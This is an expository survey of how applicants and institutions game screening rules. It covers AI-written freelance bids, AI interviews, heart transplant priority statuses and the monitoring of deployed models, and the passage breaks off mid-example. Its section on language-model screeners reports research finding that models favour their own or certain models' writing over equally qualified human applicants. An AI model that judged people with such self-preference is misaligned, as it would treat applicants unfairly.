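Freelancer.com is an online marketplace where employers post short jobs, such as building a website, and workers bid for them with a price and a brief letter. On 19 April 2023 it launched the AI Bid Writer, which writes the letter from the job description and the worker's profile with one click. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied about 5.8 million bids for programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023.

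They scored each letter by the words it shared with the job description. Their method, TF-IDF, gives a word more weight if it occurs often in a document and less if many other documents contain it. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' lists of weights, so it is 0 if they have no weighted words in common and 1 if their weights are in the same proportions. Before the launch, an applicant whose letter scored one standard deviation higher was 17% more likely to win the job.

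Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, compared with workers who had no access. This average is low because most workers with access didn't use the tool for most of their bids. The estimated effect of using it was 1.31 standard deviations. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, so the estimates are only reliable if its effect had settled by then. Workers who used to send generic letters gained the most, and the differences between workers narrowed.

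Employers responded within a month. Before the launch, about 7% of bids got a callback (a private message from the employer), and an extra standard deviation of tailoring was associated with a chance of a callback about 0.5 percentage points higher. Afterwards, this link was 52% weaker, and tailoring no longer predicted job offers. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the platform calculates from past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%.

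People who didn't use the tool also lost out, because the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for their letters, compared with 70% for letters from the tool. Some of them may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers couldn't reliably tell who had written their own letter.

These figures describe what employers did, and employers could have been wrong. Few of them hire often enough on the platform to learn from their own results. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers may instead have inferred the change from news about AI or from a sudden increase in polished letters. An employer who expects letters to be worthless will ignore them even if they still predict good work.

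### Text scores and completed jobs

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted on the same platform between January 2021 and July 2024, and followed the hiring process through to the finished job. They had a language model grade letters on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker understood the goal of the task, and counted double. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English. A letter that nearly copied another by the same worker got no marks for tailoring.

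Before ChatGPT, workers took an average of about a minute and a half between opening a job post and sending a bid. When the same worker took longer, the letter scored higher. Employers in that period were willing to pay more for workers who sent tailored letters, but not detectably more for general polish. This fits the signalling account, because a worker can write one polished letter and send it to every employer.

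| Quantity | Measure | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text score | Average, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Employers' reliance | Price cut with the same effect on hiring as one standard deviation of text score | $26 | $15 |
| Completed work | Extra chance of a five-star completed job per point of text score | 1.7 percentage points | 0.0 percentage points |

The last row compares 8,185 hired workers in the earlier sample with 1,659 in the later one. The later sample's standard error is still only 0.26 percentage points, so a link as strong as the earlier one would have been obvious. With price, reputation, country and speed of arrival held equal, the two figures are 1.6 and 0.3.

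The time a worker spent on a bid predicted five-star work almost as well in 2024 as before. But among letters written with the platform's tool, those that took longer now tended to have lower text scores. Employers still had reason to hire careful workers but could no longer identify them from their letters. The platform could show employers the time spent on each bid, but applicants would soon learn to inflate it by leaving the page open.

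Galdin and Silbert could only observe the work of people who got the job. An employer who hires someone despite a poor letter has probably seen something else to like, which hides part of the link between letters and work. They conclude that their early estimates of this link are probably too low. Employers later relied less on letters, so this bias should have shrunk over time and is unlikely to explain why the link disappeared. A five-star rating is only the employer's opinion of the work, but it comes from a different process than the letter.

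### How much hiring changed

Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without informative letters to isolate the effect of losing that signal. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers compete mainly on price, and more able workers tend to charge more. Employers have little other evidence of ability, because reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of its estimated variation.

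However, the researchers inferred ability from workers' prices and effort instead of measuring it directly. They assumed that workers choose both based on their chances of winning. The simulation also removes all the information in letters, but real employers still gave letters some weight in 2024.

There is good evidence against a large effect on the market as a whole. Cui and colleagues found no discernible change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. Tailoring also had little influence on callbacks even before the tool was introduced, explaining only about 0.03% of the variation that other characteristics of the bid did not.

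These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the simulation, the overall hiring rate falls by only 1.5%, and employers are very slightly better off because they pay less. So the totals could stay steady even if different people got the jobs. Completing a job is also easier than completing it with five stars. The wage results are harder to reconcile. Wages fall by 5% in the simulation but stayed flat in the data, though those data end five months after the launch.

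Cui and colleagues think employers adapted by relying on work histories, and warn that first-time job seekers have none. If Galdin and Silbert's 3% figure is right, work histories were a poor substitute even on Freelancer.com.

### When a writing tool helps the evaluator

A writing tool doesn't have to make applications less informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the quality of an application as the sum of the applicant's effort, expertise, boost from the tool, and random noise. In their equilibrium everyone puts in the same effort, so differences in quality come from the other three. Let expertise, boost and noise have variances σₙ², σ_g² and σ_ε², and let c be the covariance between expertise and boost. The share of the variation in expertise that an evaluator can infer from the application is then

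without the tool: σₙ² / (σₙ² + σ_ε²)

with the tool: (σₙ² + c)² / [σₙ²(σₙ² + σ_g² + 2c + σ_ε²)]

Suppose expertise and noise each have variance 1 and the boost from the tool has variance 2. Without the tool, the evaluator can infer 50% of the variation in expertise. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, this falls to 25%, because applicants differ in how much the tool helps them, much as Frankel and Kartik's borrowers differed in gaming ability. But if experts benefit much more from the tool, so that the covariance c between expertise and the boost is 1, the share rises to 67%. With these variances, the tool helps the evaluator when c exceeds about 0.62.

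Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 343 people who wrote job applications or start-up pitches. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with permission to use it. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience estimated the chance that each writer was an expert, knowing which pitches came from the ChatGPT round. The researchers knew whether each writer was an expert in the field, even for writers an employer would have rejected, which is information the Freelancer.com studies lacked.

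They report that ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4% to 9%, but the 4% is a rise in the evaluators' uncertainty, and the 9% is an average change in the logarithm of their squared error. The evaluators were hardly less accurate, as their mean squared error rose only from 0.304 to 0.308, which could easily be chance. They became more hesitant with ChatGPT, making fewer nearly perfect guesses (19% of the total, down from 22%) but also slightly fewer very bad ones (16%, down from 17%).

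The evaluators were inaccurate from the start. Half the pitches came from experts, so answering "50%" every time would have given a squared error of 0.25, lower than theirs in either round.

The effect reversed among writers from non-English-speaking countries. ChatGPT helped the experts in this group more than the non-experts, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately. An employer with international applicants could therefore find that ChatGPT makes ability harder to judge in one group and easier in another.

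### Language models as screeners

People judged the applications in all of these studies, so extending the results to automated screening is an inference. It is plausible because employers can decide to discount a letter, whereas a trained model's weights stay the same until someone changes them. The model might therefore keep scoring tailored text highly long after employers had stopped valuing it.

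Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested language models that screen applications without special training. They took 50 real CVs for each of ten job advertisements and had eleven models write a letter for every candidate. Nine of those models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, using the CV, the letter or both, in 414,000 evaluations.

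When the screeners saw only the letter, they rewarded similarity to the job advertisement most, giving it almost three times the weight of the next feature of the writing. Employers on Freelancer.com had learned to discount a similar measure. The same candidate's score also differed by about one point between letters written by the most and least favoured models. For comparison, the CVs of well-matched candidates scored 2.25 points higher than those of moderately matched ones.

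The effect shrank when the screeners also had the CV. The most favoured writer's advantage over the average fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. In the worst combination, where the stronger half of the candidates used a disfavoured model and the weaker half a favoured one, about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places, in addition to about two who lost theirs even when everyone used the same model. "Stronger" here means only that the screener had ranked the person's CV higher, and none of these people had applied for the jobs.

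Applicants who write without AI may be at a greater disadvantage when a language model screens résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI became common and had language models produce their own versions. Most of the models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even with controls for content quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés.

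Telling the model to ignore who wrote the résumé, or taking a vote among several models, reduced this self-preference by 17% to 63%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Pagan and colleagues found almost no self-preference in one of their nine screeners, Claude Haiku 4.5.

Both experiments show that applicants can game an automated screen through their choice of writing tool, but neither measured how applicants later performed on the job. The results therefore can't show whether the scores ever predicted good work or whether they have stopped doing so.

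### AI-led interviews

If application text has become easy to produce, an employer can ask for something harder. Some now use AI systems to interview far more applicants than their recruiters could. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the researchers work. In one, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview, and the researchers randomly chose which applicants' interview reports recruiters would see. A hiring manager who didn't know about the reports then interviewed the people on each shortlist. Of those shortlisted with the reports, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted from résumés alone.

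The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so its size is uncertain. In the other experiment, where the AI interview was part of a normal application, the difference was 20 points with a standard error of 11.8. About 21% of those who completed that interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. A human expert who checked 60 interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about skills.

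The interview takes 30 to 40 minutes, and three quarters of the people invited didn't complete it. The employer gets better information partly by making applicants do more, as with a stricter credit cutoff. Both experiments used another interview as the outcome, which is only a proxy for good work.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) measured outcomes closer to job performance. The study randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice of the two. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also reports that job starts rose by 18% and the number of people still employed after 30 days rose by 17%.

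All these percentages are shares of everyone who applied. Since starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same amount, the proportion of new employees who stayed for a month hardly changed. The AI interviews led recruiters to hire more people who were about as likely to stay, with no sign that they were better hires. Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in productivity, but *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that only some of the hires had performance records. The study is the best evidence here that an automated step can widen hiring without lowering standards, but because its AI gathered information for people to judge, it doesn't show that the same holds when an AI does the judging.

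### Comparing hires with equal scores

An employer can test its screen by comparing the job performance of people hired before and after applicants began to use writing tools, at equal screening scores. The scores have to come from the same version of the screening model, so an employer that has updated the model should rescore the old applications. The performance rating should come from someone who hasn't seen the score or the application, such as a supervisor or a colleague who marks a sample of work.

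Suppose 80% of high-scoring hires used to do good work, compared with 60% of low-scoring ones. If both figures fall by ten points, the score separates good hires from bad as well as before, and something else has probably changed, such as the difficulty of the job. If only the figure for high scorers falls, to 70%, the score has lost half its power to separate them. The employer needs to look at the gap between the two groups as well as the level of performance, because AI tools may also help people do the job. Performance could then stay high at every score even though the letters no longer predicted who would do good work.

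The check needs more hires than many employers have. Suppose the share of high-scoring hires who do good work falls from 80% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall with a conventional statistical test, an employer would need about 290 high-scoring hires from each period. It would also need some low-scoring hires, preferably chosen at random, because a recruiter who overrides a low score usually has a reason to expect good work.

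Applicants took up writing tools gradually, while the economy and the jobs were also changing. A large employer can account for those other changes by comparing jobs where the screen used application text with similar jobs where it used only other evidence, such as a supervised test. If high scorers began to do worse only in the jobs screened on application text, the text is the most likely cause.

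## Medical triage: testing whether a priority rule rewards need or treatment

Doctors provide the evidence of how urgently a patient needs a heart transplant, and part of that evidence is the treatment they choose. The US rules for allocating donor hearts count some treatments as signs of urgency, so a patient on a mechanical pump can rank above one on drugs.

The rules act as a classifier, although they are not a trained model. They sort patients into six "statuses", which stand in for the risk that a patient will soon die without a transplant, since nobody can observe that risk directly. Acceptance here means a higher status, and gaming means a higher status for a patient whose need has not increased. The word "improvement" doesn't apply, because nobody wants a patient to become more urgent.

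### The six statuses

Until October 2018, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating donor hearts, divided adult heart transplant candidates into three tiers. The top tier grouped patients with very different risks of dying. James and Smith (2024), in *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, report that waiting-list mortality in that tier ranged from 4.8% for patients with an infected implanted pump to 35.7% for those on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. According to HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, this mix left waiting time as the main way to rank patients within the tier.

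The table lists the main ways to qualify for each new status. An LVAD (left ventricular assist device) is a pump that surgeons implant for long-term use, and inotropes are drugs that help the heart muscle contract.

| Status | Main ways to qualify |
|---|---|
| 1 | ECMO, or life-threatening heart rhythms with an LVAD |
| 2 | A balloon pump or another temporary pump on a catheter, or a failing LVAD |
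| 3 | Inotropes at a high dose or in combination, or other LVAD complications |
| 4 | A stable LVAD, or certain heart diseases that pumps rarely help |
| 5 and 6 | Less urgent cases |

Treatment is a reasonable sign of urgency, since doctors usually reserve more invasive options for sicker patients. The rules also require physical evidence. A patient with a balloon pump, which inflates and deflates inside the aorta to help the heart, normally reaches status 2 only if measurements show cardiogenic shock, meaning the heart can't pump enough blood. One requirement is a systolic blood pressure below 90 mmHg.

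But a doctor can treat a patient in shock with either drugs or a pump, and the pump brings a higher status. Bradbrook, Lindblad and colleagues, in *Changes to Adult Heart Allocation Improve Candidate Stratification*, report 1,891 transplants per 100 patient-years in status 2 and 305 in status 3, a ratio of about six. The ratio is closer to three in the analysis by Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues (2023), in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*

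According to Carmack (2023), *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, a briefing for OPTN's board, commenters predicted in 2016 that hospitals would use balloon pumps to raise their patients' status, because these pumps are easier to insert than other devices. OPTN's heart committee tightened the criteria but kept balloon pumps in status 2, since patients who had them were dying at about the same rate as others in that status. Those death rates came from the old system, in which patients on two inotropes could share the top tier with patients on temporary pumps, so doctors had less to gain by choosing a pump. In June 2018 the network's ethics committee warned that doctors could raise a patient's priority with more advanced treatment "even in the absence of true medical necessity".

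### What a device can change

A device can change a patient's status, condition and chance of a transplant. All three affect how many people die while waiting, so a low number of deaths is hard to interpret.

Suppose a patient treated with drugs has a 0.4% daily chance of dying and a 2% daily chance of receiving a heart. The chance of dying before a transplant is then 0.4/2.4, or one in six. If a doctor inserts a pump that raises the patient's status on the waiting list but doesn't change their condition, and the daily chance of a heart rises to 10%, the chance of dying first falls to 0.4/10.4, or one in 26.

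Deaths per day of waiting are a better measure of urgency than the share of patients who die, because the daily risk in this example stays at 0.4%. But if the pump works and halves the risk to 0.2%, the patient becomes less urgent while moving up the list. A researcher who sees only the 0.2% can't tell whether the pump is keeping a very sick patient alive or the patient was never very sick.

The pump also affects other patients, because it doesn't add to the supply of hearts. Everyone whom the patient overtakes has to wait longer.

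### Device use after 2018

James and Smith cite an analysis in which the share of transplant recipients who had a temporary device beforehand rose from 13.5% to 44.5%, while the share with an LVAD fell from 41.8% to 21.2%. They also cite an analysis by Huckaby and colleagues, in which balloon pump use rose from 7.0% of recipients to 24.9%.

These figures overstate the change in treatment because they include only people who received a heart. The new rules send more hearts to patients with temporary devices, so the share of recipients with devices would have risen even if every doctor had kept treating patients as before.

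Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, avoided this problem by looking at patients when they first joined the list. They compared 1,567 people who joined between December 2018 and April 2019 with 1,606 who had joined in the same months a year earlier. They used the earlier patients' treatments, diagnoses and measurements to work out which status each would have had under the new rules. This gave them the mix of statuses to expect if neither patients nor medical practice had changed.

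The share of patients in status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than expected, while statuses 3, 4 and 6 had fewer patients than expected. Use of low-dose inotropes fell by 18 points and use of balloon pumps rose by 4. The largest rise, 12 points, was in exceptions, which are requests to give a patient a higher status than the standard criteria allow. In James and Smith's interpretation, patients' characteristics alone did not explain the new distribution. In *Geographic Variation in Candidate Listing Behavior Under the New Heart Allocation Policy* (2021), Ran, Chung and colleagues found more use of the high-priority statuses than expected at almost all transplant centres.

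Parker and colleagues' figures probably understate the use of balloon pumps, because many patients get one after joining the list. Chouairi, Mullan and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of the new heart allocation policy*, studied patients with three kinds of heart disease for which pumps and inotropes do little good. Under the new policy, most of these patients joined the list in status 4 but had reached status 2 by the time they had a transplant.

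| Type of heart disease | Balloon pump on joining the list, before and after | Balloon pump at transplant, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | 5.5%, 14.8% | 9.9%, 31.0% |
| Hypertrophic | 2.5%, 6.7% | 9.4%, 25.2% |
| Congenital | 1.6%, 7.7% | 6.4%, 15.7% |

Chouairi and colleagues suggest that the status a pump brings may explain the increase better than its clinical benefit does. The increase is the strongest evidence that doctors were responding to the rule, since the usual medical reason for a pump is weak in these patients. The rise in pump use on joining the list is too large to attribute to chance in the restrictive and congenital groups, though not in the smaller hypertrophic group. But some of these patients may have deserved more priority than status 4 gave them. Chouairi and colleagues note concerns that people with these diseases die on the list as often as patients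 in higher statuses but have trouble qualifying for those statuses. For such patients, the higher status that came with a pump may have corrected an error in the rules.

### Other explanations for the increase

More device use doesn't prove gaming, because sicker patients or better care could also produce it. Huckaby and colleagues found that patients with balloon pumps had similar characteristics before and after the change, which is evidence against a large shift towards healthier patients. O'Connell and colleagues found that patients with pumps who didn't receive a transplant were more likely than before to leave the list because their condition had worsened. The devices were also changing, and the newest Impella, a pump that draws blood out of the heart through a catheter, gained approval in 2019.

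Later data on deaths suggest the opposite. Hanff and colleagues studied 3,638 candidates in status 2, 46% of whom had qualified with a balloon pump. These patients died or became too sick for a transplant at about the same rate as status 3 patients on high-dose inotropes. OPTN's three-year review also found that the death rate of patients with balloon pumps had moved closer to that of status 3 patients. The 2016 committee had relied on the link between balloon pumps and deaths, which weakened once having a pump gave patients higher priority.

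Some doctors told OPTN that the low death rate showed the pumps were working. The data can't rule this out, because nobody knows how the same patients would have done on drugs. James and Smith say there is little evidence to guide the choice between the two treatments. A trial that randomly assigned suitable patients to pumps or drugs would show how much of the low death rate is due to the pumps.

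The evidence that the rules changed treatment is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the patients didn't need their priority. It is also unclear what doctors should have done differently. Among patients who received an LVAD, the share who had a transplant within 14 months fell from 34.8% to 18.6% after the rules changed. A doctor who chooses a temporary device to avoid that delay may be acting in the patient's interest, because the new rules have changed which treatment offers the best chance.

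The patient still bears the risks of the device. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) calls the practice the "device game" and lists bleeding and poor blood flow to the abdominal organs among the possible harms of a balloon pump. If every hospital inserts more pumps, more patients face these risks but there are no more donor hearts.

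### Exceptions to the standard criteria

The designers of the six statuses hoped that more categories would reduce the need for exceptions. Instead, the share of recipients who had an exception at the time of transplant rose from 10% to 32%, according to research that Coemans and colleagues cite. In July 2025, OPTN (2025) reported that exceptions made up over 60% of adult status 1 assignments and over 50% of those in status 2.

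To get an exception, a doctor must argue that the patient's need is as urgent as that of others in the requested status. The patient moves up as soon as the hospital submits the request, and a regional board reviews it afterwards. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, examined every adult who joined the list between October 2018 and May 2025. Of 30,369 candidates, 11,508 (38%) had at least one request, and the boards approved 96.9% of all requests.

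The boards typically received a request three days after the patient had moved up. Of the patients with requests, 3,007 (26%) had a transplant before the board received the form. If the boards took another three days to decide, about 43% had their transplant before the decision.

The boards later denied the requests of 174 of these early recipients. Ahn and colleagues had matching records for 163 of the hearts, and estimated that the recipients had overtaken 11,374 other candidates. Each heart could have gone to only one person, so far fewer candidates lost a transplant. Within six weeks, 1.4% of the overtaken candidates had died or become too sick for a transplant, and 34% had received another heart.

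A high approval rate could mean that doctors request exceptions only for patients who need them. Deaths on the waiting list are a partial check on this. Coemans and colleagues followed 17,116 candidates and compared patients who had exceptions with those who met the standard criteria. The table shows their rates of death and transplant as multiples of the rates in status 6. Deaths include removals from the list because of worsening health.

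| Status | Death, standard | Death, exception | Transplant, standard | Transplant, exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 31.5 | 29.8 | 29.9 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 21.3 | 21.1 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

In the top two statuses, patients with exceptions died at rates 28% and 24% lower than those without, but received hearts just as quickly. *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution* (Fatma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study with larger gaps, of 51% and 61%.

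Coemans and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these exceptions are in roughly the right tier. Patients with status 2 exceptions died at a lower rate than other status 2 patients, but at three times the rate of standard patients in status 3, so moving them down would have been a bigger mistake than leaving them in status 2. In statuses 3 and 4, patients with exceptions were in more danger than standard patients. These averages are a good defence of exceptions overall, but they can't show whether each status combines some very urgent patients with others who could safely wait.

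### Results of the 2018 rules

James and Smith report from OPTN's three-year review that the median wait for a transplant fell from 242 days to 78, and that the statuses rank patients by their risk of dying on the list. Death rates in the table above follow the same order, falling steeply from status 1 to status 4. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing Heart Transplantation Policy Changes* reports that waiting-list deaths among the most urgent patients fell from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years. Bradbrook and colleagues found no significant change in six-month survival after transplant, which was 93.6% before the policy changes and 92.7% after them.

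The new rules don't fully explain the shorter waits, because the supply of donor hearts grew over the same period. Hospitals began to accept more hearts from donors with hepatitis C and from donors whose hearts had stopped beating, and more hearts came from people who had died of overdoses. The ranking by risk is better evidence for the rules, because a larger supply wouldn't by itself put the statuses in the right order.

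None of this rules out gaming. The six statuses can separate the sickest patients from the rest even if some patients with balloon pumps rank higher than they should. A hospital that checked only whether the statuses were in the right order would miss this problem because it occurs within status 2.

### A continuous risk score

Researchers have proposed replacing the statuses with a score that estimates risk more directly. The US candidate risk score (US-CRS) runs from 1 to 50 and predicts the risk of death on the waiting list within six weeks. A score of 40 or more puts a patient in about the top fifth, by predicted risk, of the group used to build the score.

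Fatma and colleagues count five of its seven inputs as coming from blood tests: albumin, bilirubin, kidney function, BNP (a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain), and which version of the BNP test the hospital used. Albumin and bilirubin partly reflect the state of the liver. Ahn and colleagues also count five laboratory inputs, but they include sodium and treat the two BNP tests as one input.

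One of the other two inputs is whether the patient has an LVAD. The other is whether the patient has ever had ECMO, a temporary LVAD that requires surgery, or a device supporting both sides of the heart that keeps the patient in hospital. Balloon pumps and temporary catheter pumps don't count.

Fatma and colleagues applied the score to 2,143 patients in the top two statuses between 2019 and 2022.

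| | Median score | Score below 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Status 1, standard criteria | 50 | 2% |
| Status 1, exception | 45 | 33% |
| Status 2, standard criteria | 46 | 19% |
| Status 2, exception | 42 | 41% |

They conclude that most exceptions went to patients with high scores, but many went to patients with relatively low urgency. This fits the mixture that Coemans and colleagues' averages could have hidden.

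The status 1 comparison is less reliable than it looks because the score counts devices. In Fatma and colleagues' data, 72% of standard status 1 patients were on ECMO, compared with 5% of those with exceptions, so part of the gap in scores comes from the device input. Coemans and colleagues, using national data from almost the same years, found ECMO in 54% of status 1 patients with exceptions. The two studies selected patients differently, which may explain the difference, but if the 5% figure reflects missing records, Fatma and colleagues' scores for patients with exceptions are too low. The status 2 comparison avoids most of this problem because few patients in either group had a device that counts as short-term support.

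The score also ranks patients less well in the top two statuses, where accuracy matters most. Its AUROC there was 0.72 for standard patients and 0.68 for those with exceptions, compared with above 0.8 in statuses 3 and 4. Fatma and colleagues infer from the overlapping confidence intervals that the score is equally accurate for both groups, but the intervals are wide enough that they could overlap even if accuracy differed.

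### Incentives under the new score

Ahn and colleagues write that the score doesn't depend on the choice of therapy. This is true of balloon pumps, so the score would remove the incentive behind much of the change since 2018. But the score does depend on therapy through its two device inputs, and ECMO would still count after a patient came off it. Few doctors are likely to use ECMO or heart surgery just to gain points, since both are much more dangerous than a balloon pump, but a doctor who was undecided would have a reason to choose them.

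The LVAD input could work in the opposite direction. Most patients with an LVAD have a low risk of dying on the waiting list, so the score presumably gives them less priority. If it does, doctors would still have a reason to avoid implanting one in a patient who needs a transplant.

Blood tests are harder to manipulate than the choice of a device, but hospitals choose when to do them. A treatment that helps the patient may also improve the results and lower the score, so a hospital would have a reason to test before treatment starts. No study has measured how hospitals would respond. The score was developed using data from patients whose doctors had nothing to gain from a bad blood test, just as OPTN's committee judged balloon pumps by their record under the old rules.

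At present, putting a patient on a pump can move them across a priority boundary and multiply their chance of a transplant. A continuous score has no such boundaries, so a slightly worse test result would bring only slightly more priority. Anagnostides and colleagues still expect any continuous score to be open to manipulation. OPTN is considering a broader system of this kind, called continuous distribution, which would add points for other disadvantages, such as a blood type that makes it hard to find a matching heart. Fatma and colleagues would keep exceptions for patients whose scores are inaccurate, so hospitals could still use exceptions to raise a patient's priority.

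### Recent changes to the rules

OPTN has meanwhile tried to improve the existing statuses. Its board approved a stricter rule for balloon pumps and temporary catheter pumps on 4 December 2023, according to OPTN's 2023 notice. Carmack explains that a hospital must first show that inotropes failed to stabilise the patient. To keep the patient in status 2 after 14 days, it must show that the patient is still on inotropes and can't do without the pump. The rule makes allowances for emergencies and for patients in whom inotropes cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

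OPTN estimated that 65% to 83% of the patients who had qualified with a balloon pump between 2018 and 2021 would have failed the new test. This is a poor guide to how many will fail in future. The old form for status 2 didn't ask about inotropes, so some patients may have received them without a record, and hospitals can now meet the rule by trying inotropes first. Commenters also worried that hospitals would request exceptions instead. In July 2025, OPTN's heart committee aimed to bring the rule into force that September, and the studies described here don't cover the period since then.

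A separate change gives more priority to patients who have had an LVAD for a long time. Under OPTN's *Escalation of Status for Time on Left Ventricular Assist Device*, which the board approved in June 2025, they qualify for status 3 after six years and status 2 after eight. Time on the device is much harder to game than the choice of pump, because a doctor can't speed it up. *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* gives September 2026 as the planned start of the change and argues that six to eight years is too long to wait.

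Reform of exceptions has moved more slowly. In August 2025, OPTN (2025) recorded proposals to review exceptions before a patient moves up, use a single national board for adults, and limit how long an exception can last. The committee was still planning the project in December, according to its agenda (OPTN, *Heart Transplantation Committee*, 2025).

The main argument against reviewing requests first is that patients might die while the board decides. Ahn and colleagues found that 1.1% of patients with requests died or became too sick for a transplant before the board received the form. Another 26% had transplants in that time, and some of them might also have died or become too sick if they had been made to wait. Evidence from the liver transplant system is somewhat reassuring. After it introduced a national board that reviews requests in advance, decisions came faster and approval rates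 fell, with no effect on deaths among waiting patients.

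## Monitoring a deployed model for a label that has failed

Data from before the 2018 transplant rules couldn't show how doctors would respond to them. Training data likewise can't show how people will respond to a model, so its owner needs to keep checking it after deployment. Most owners compare the model's scores with the outcomes that follow. This comparison reveals some failures, but different failures can produce similar results, and it may miss a wrong label entirely.

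### Patterns in scores and outcomes

In the first four rows of this table, a high score is favourable, such as a high predicted chance of repaying a loan. In the last two, it means a high risk of a bad outcome.

| What has happened | Scores | Outcomes among people with the same score | Data that would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Rise | Worsen | The same people's earlier inputs |
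| Improvement | Rise | Stay about the same, so good outcomes rise in total | The same people's outcomes over time |
| Wrong label | Need not change | Match the prediction on the recorded label, but not on an independent measure | An audit of the true outcome |
| Ordinary population change | Rise or fall | Stay the same if only the mix of people has changed, but move if conditions have | A similar group that the model doesn't affect |
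| Doctors act on a warning and prevent the outcome | Need not change | Better than predicted at high risk | Treatment records, or a group treated without the model |
| Doctors withhold useful treatment because of a poor prediction | Need not change | Worse than predicted at high risk | The same |

Gaming is easy to confuse with other problems. Subprime loans also showed rising scores and worsening outcomes, but the evidence pointed to a change in how lenders chose borrowers. A recession can increase defaults at every score. To tell these causes apart from gaming, a lender that keeps old applications can compare people whose number of accounts jumped shortly before they applied with people who had held the same number for years. Gaming should raise defaults mainly among those with a recent jump, while a recession or a change in the lender's own checks should affect both groups.

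The share of qualified applicants can rise because people improved or because different people applied. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), improvement raises the share of qualified people by turning unqualified people into qualified ones. An advertising campaign that attracts more reliable applicants would also raise this share among a lender's applicants. To learn whether people improved, the lender has to follow the same people over time, and even then a stronger economy might explain the change.

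Sometimes the institution that supplies the inputs manipulates them. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) models health insurance plans that choose which diagnoses to report, when more diagnoses bring higher payments. Plans differ in how averse they are to gaming, and those that game report more diagnoses than their members have. A regulator could look for plans with unusually high rates of reported diagnoses, but would have to allow for some plans having sicker members.

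An experiment can test whether the model itself is causing a change in the data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) proposes temporarily replacing the model with a fixed pattern of predictions. The test divides people into groups by the value of one input, gives everyone in a group the same prediction, and alternates the groups' predictions over time. If cases become more common in whichever groups are currently receiving a particular prediction, the predictions are influencing the data. During the test, predictions don't depend on anyone's merits, so the method might suit online advertising but would be hard to justify for loans or hospital care.

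### Gaming and the outcome rate at given inputs

According to the table, gaming worsens outcomes among people with the same score. A 2025 paper by König and colleagues seems to contradict this. Its review of earlier work cites Guy Horowitz and Nir Rosenfeld as showing that gaming changes only the distribution of inputs, P(X), while improvement also changes the outcome rate at given inputs, P(Y | X). A reader who relied on that sentence would take a fall in P(Y | X) as evidence against gaming.

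Horowitz and Rosenfeld's own paper, *Causal Strategic Classification*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It divides a model's inputs into causal ones, which affect the outcome, and correlative ones, which don't affect it but are related to unobserved causes. After people respond to the model, their outcomes depend on their new causal inputs and on the unobserved causes, which they can't change.

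If the model uses correlative inputs, alone or with causal ones, both P(X) and P(Y | X) can change, because people who change only the correlative inputs keep their old outcomes. If the model uses only causal inputs, and these are independent of the unobserved causes, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) likewise describes the outcome rate at given inputs as changing under manipulation and staying fixed under improvement.

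The two accounts differ in what X could mean. Horowitz and Rosenfeld use X for the inputs the model receives after people have responded. If X meant people's original inputs, gaming would leave P(Y | X) unchanged because it changes nobody's outcome, while improvement would raise P(Y | X). The lender whose applicants opened dummy accounts illustrates both meanings. Each cell gives the repayment rate first for people with several accounts, then for people without them.

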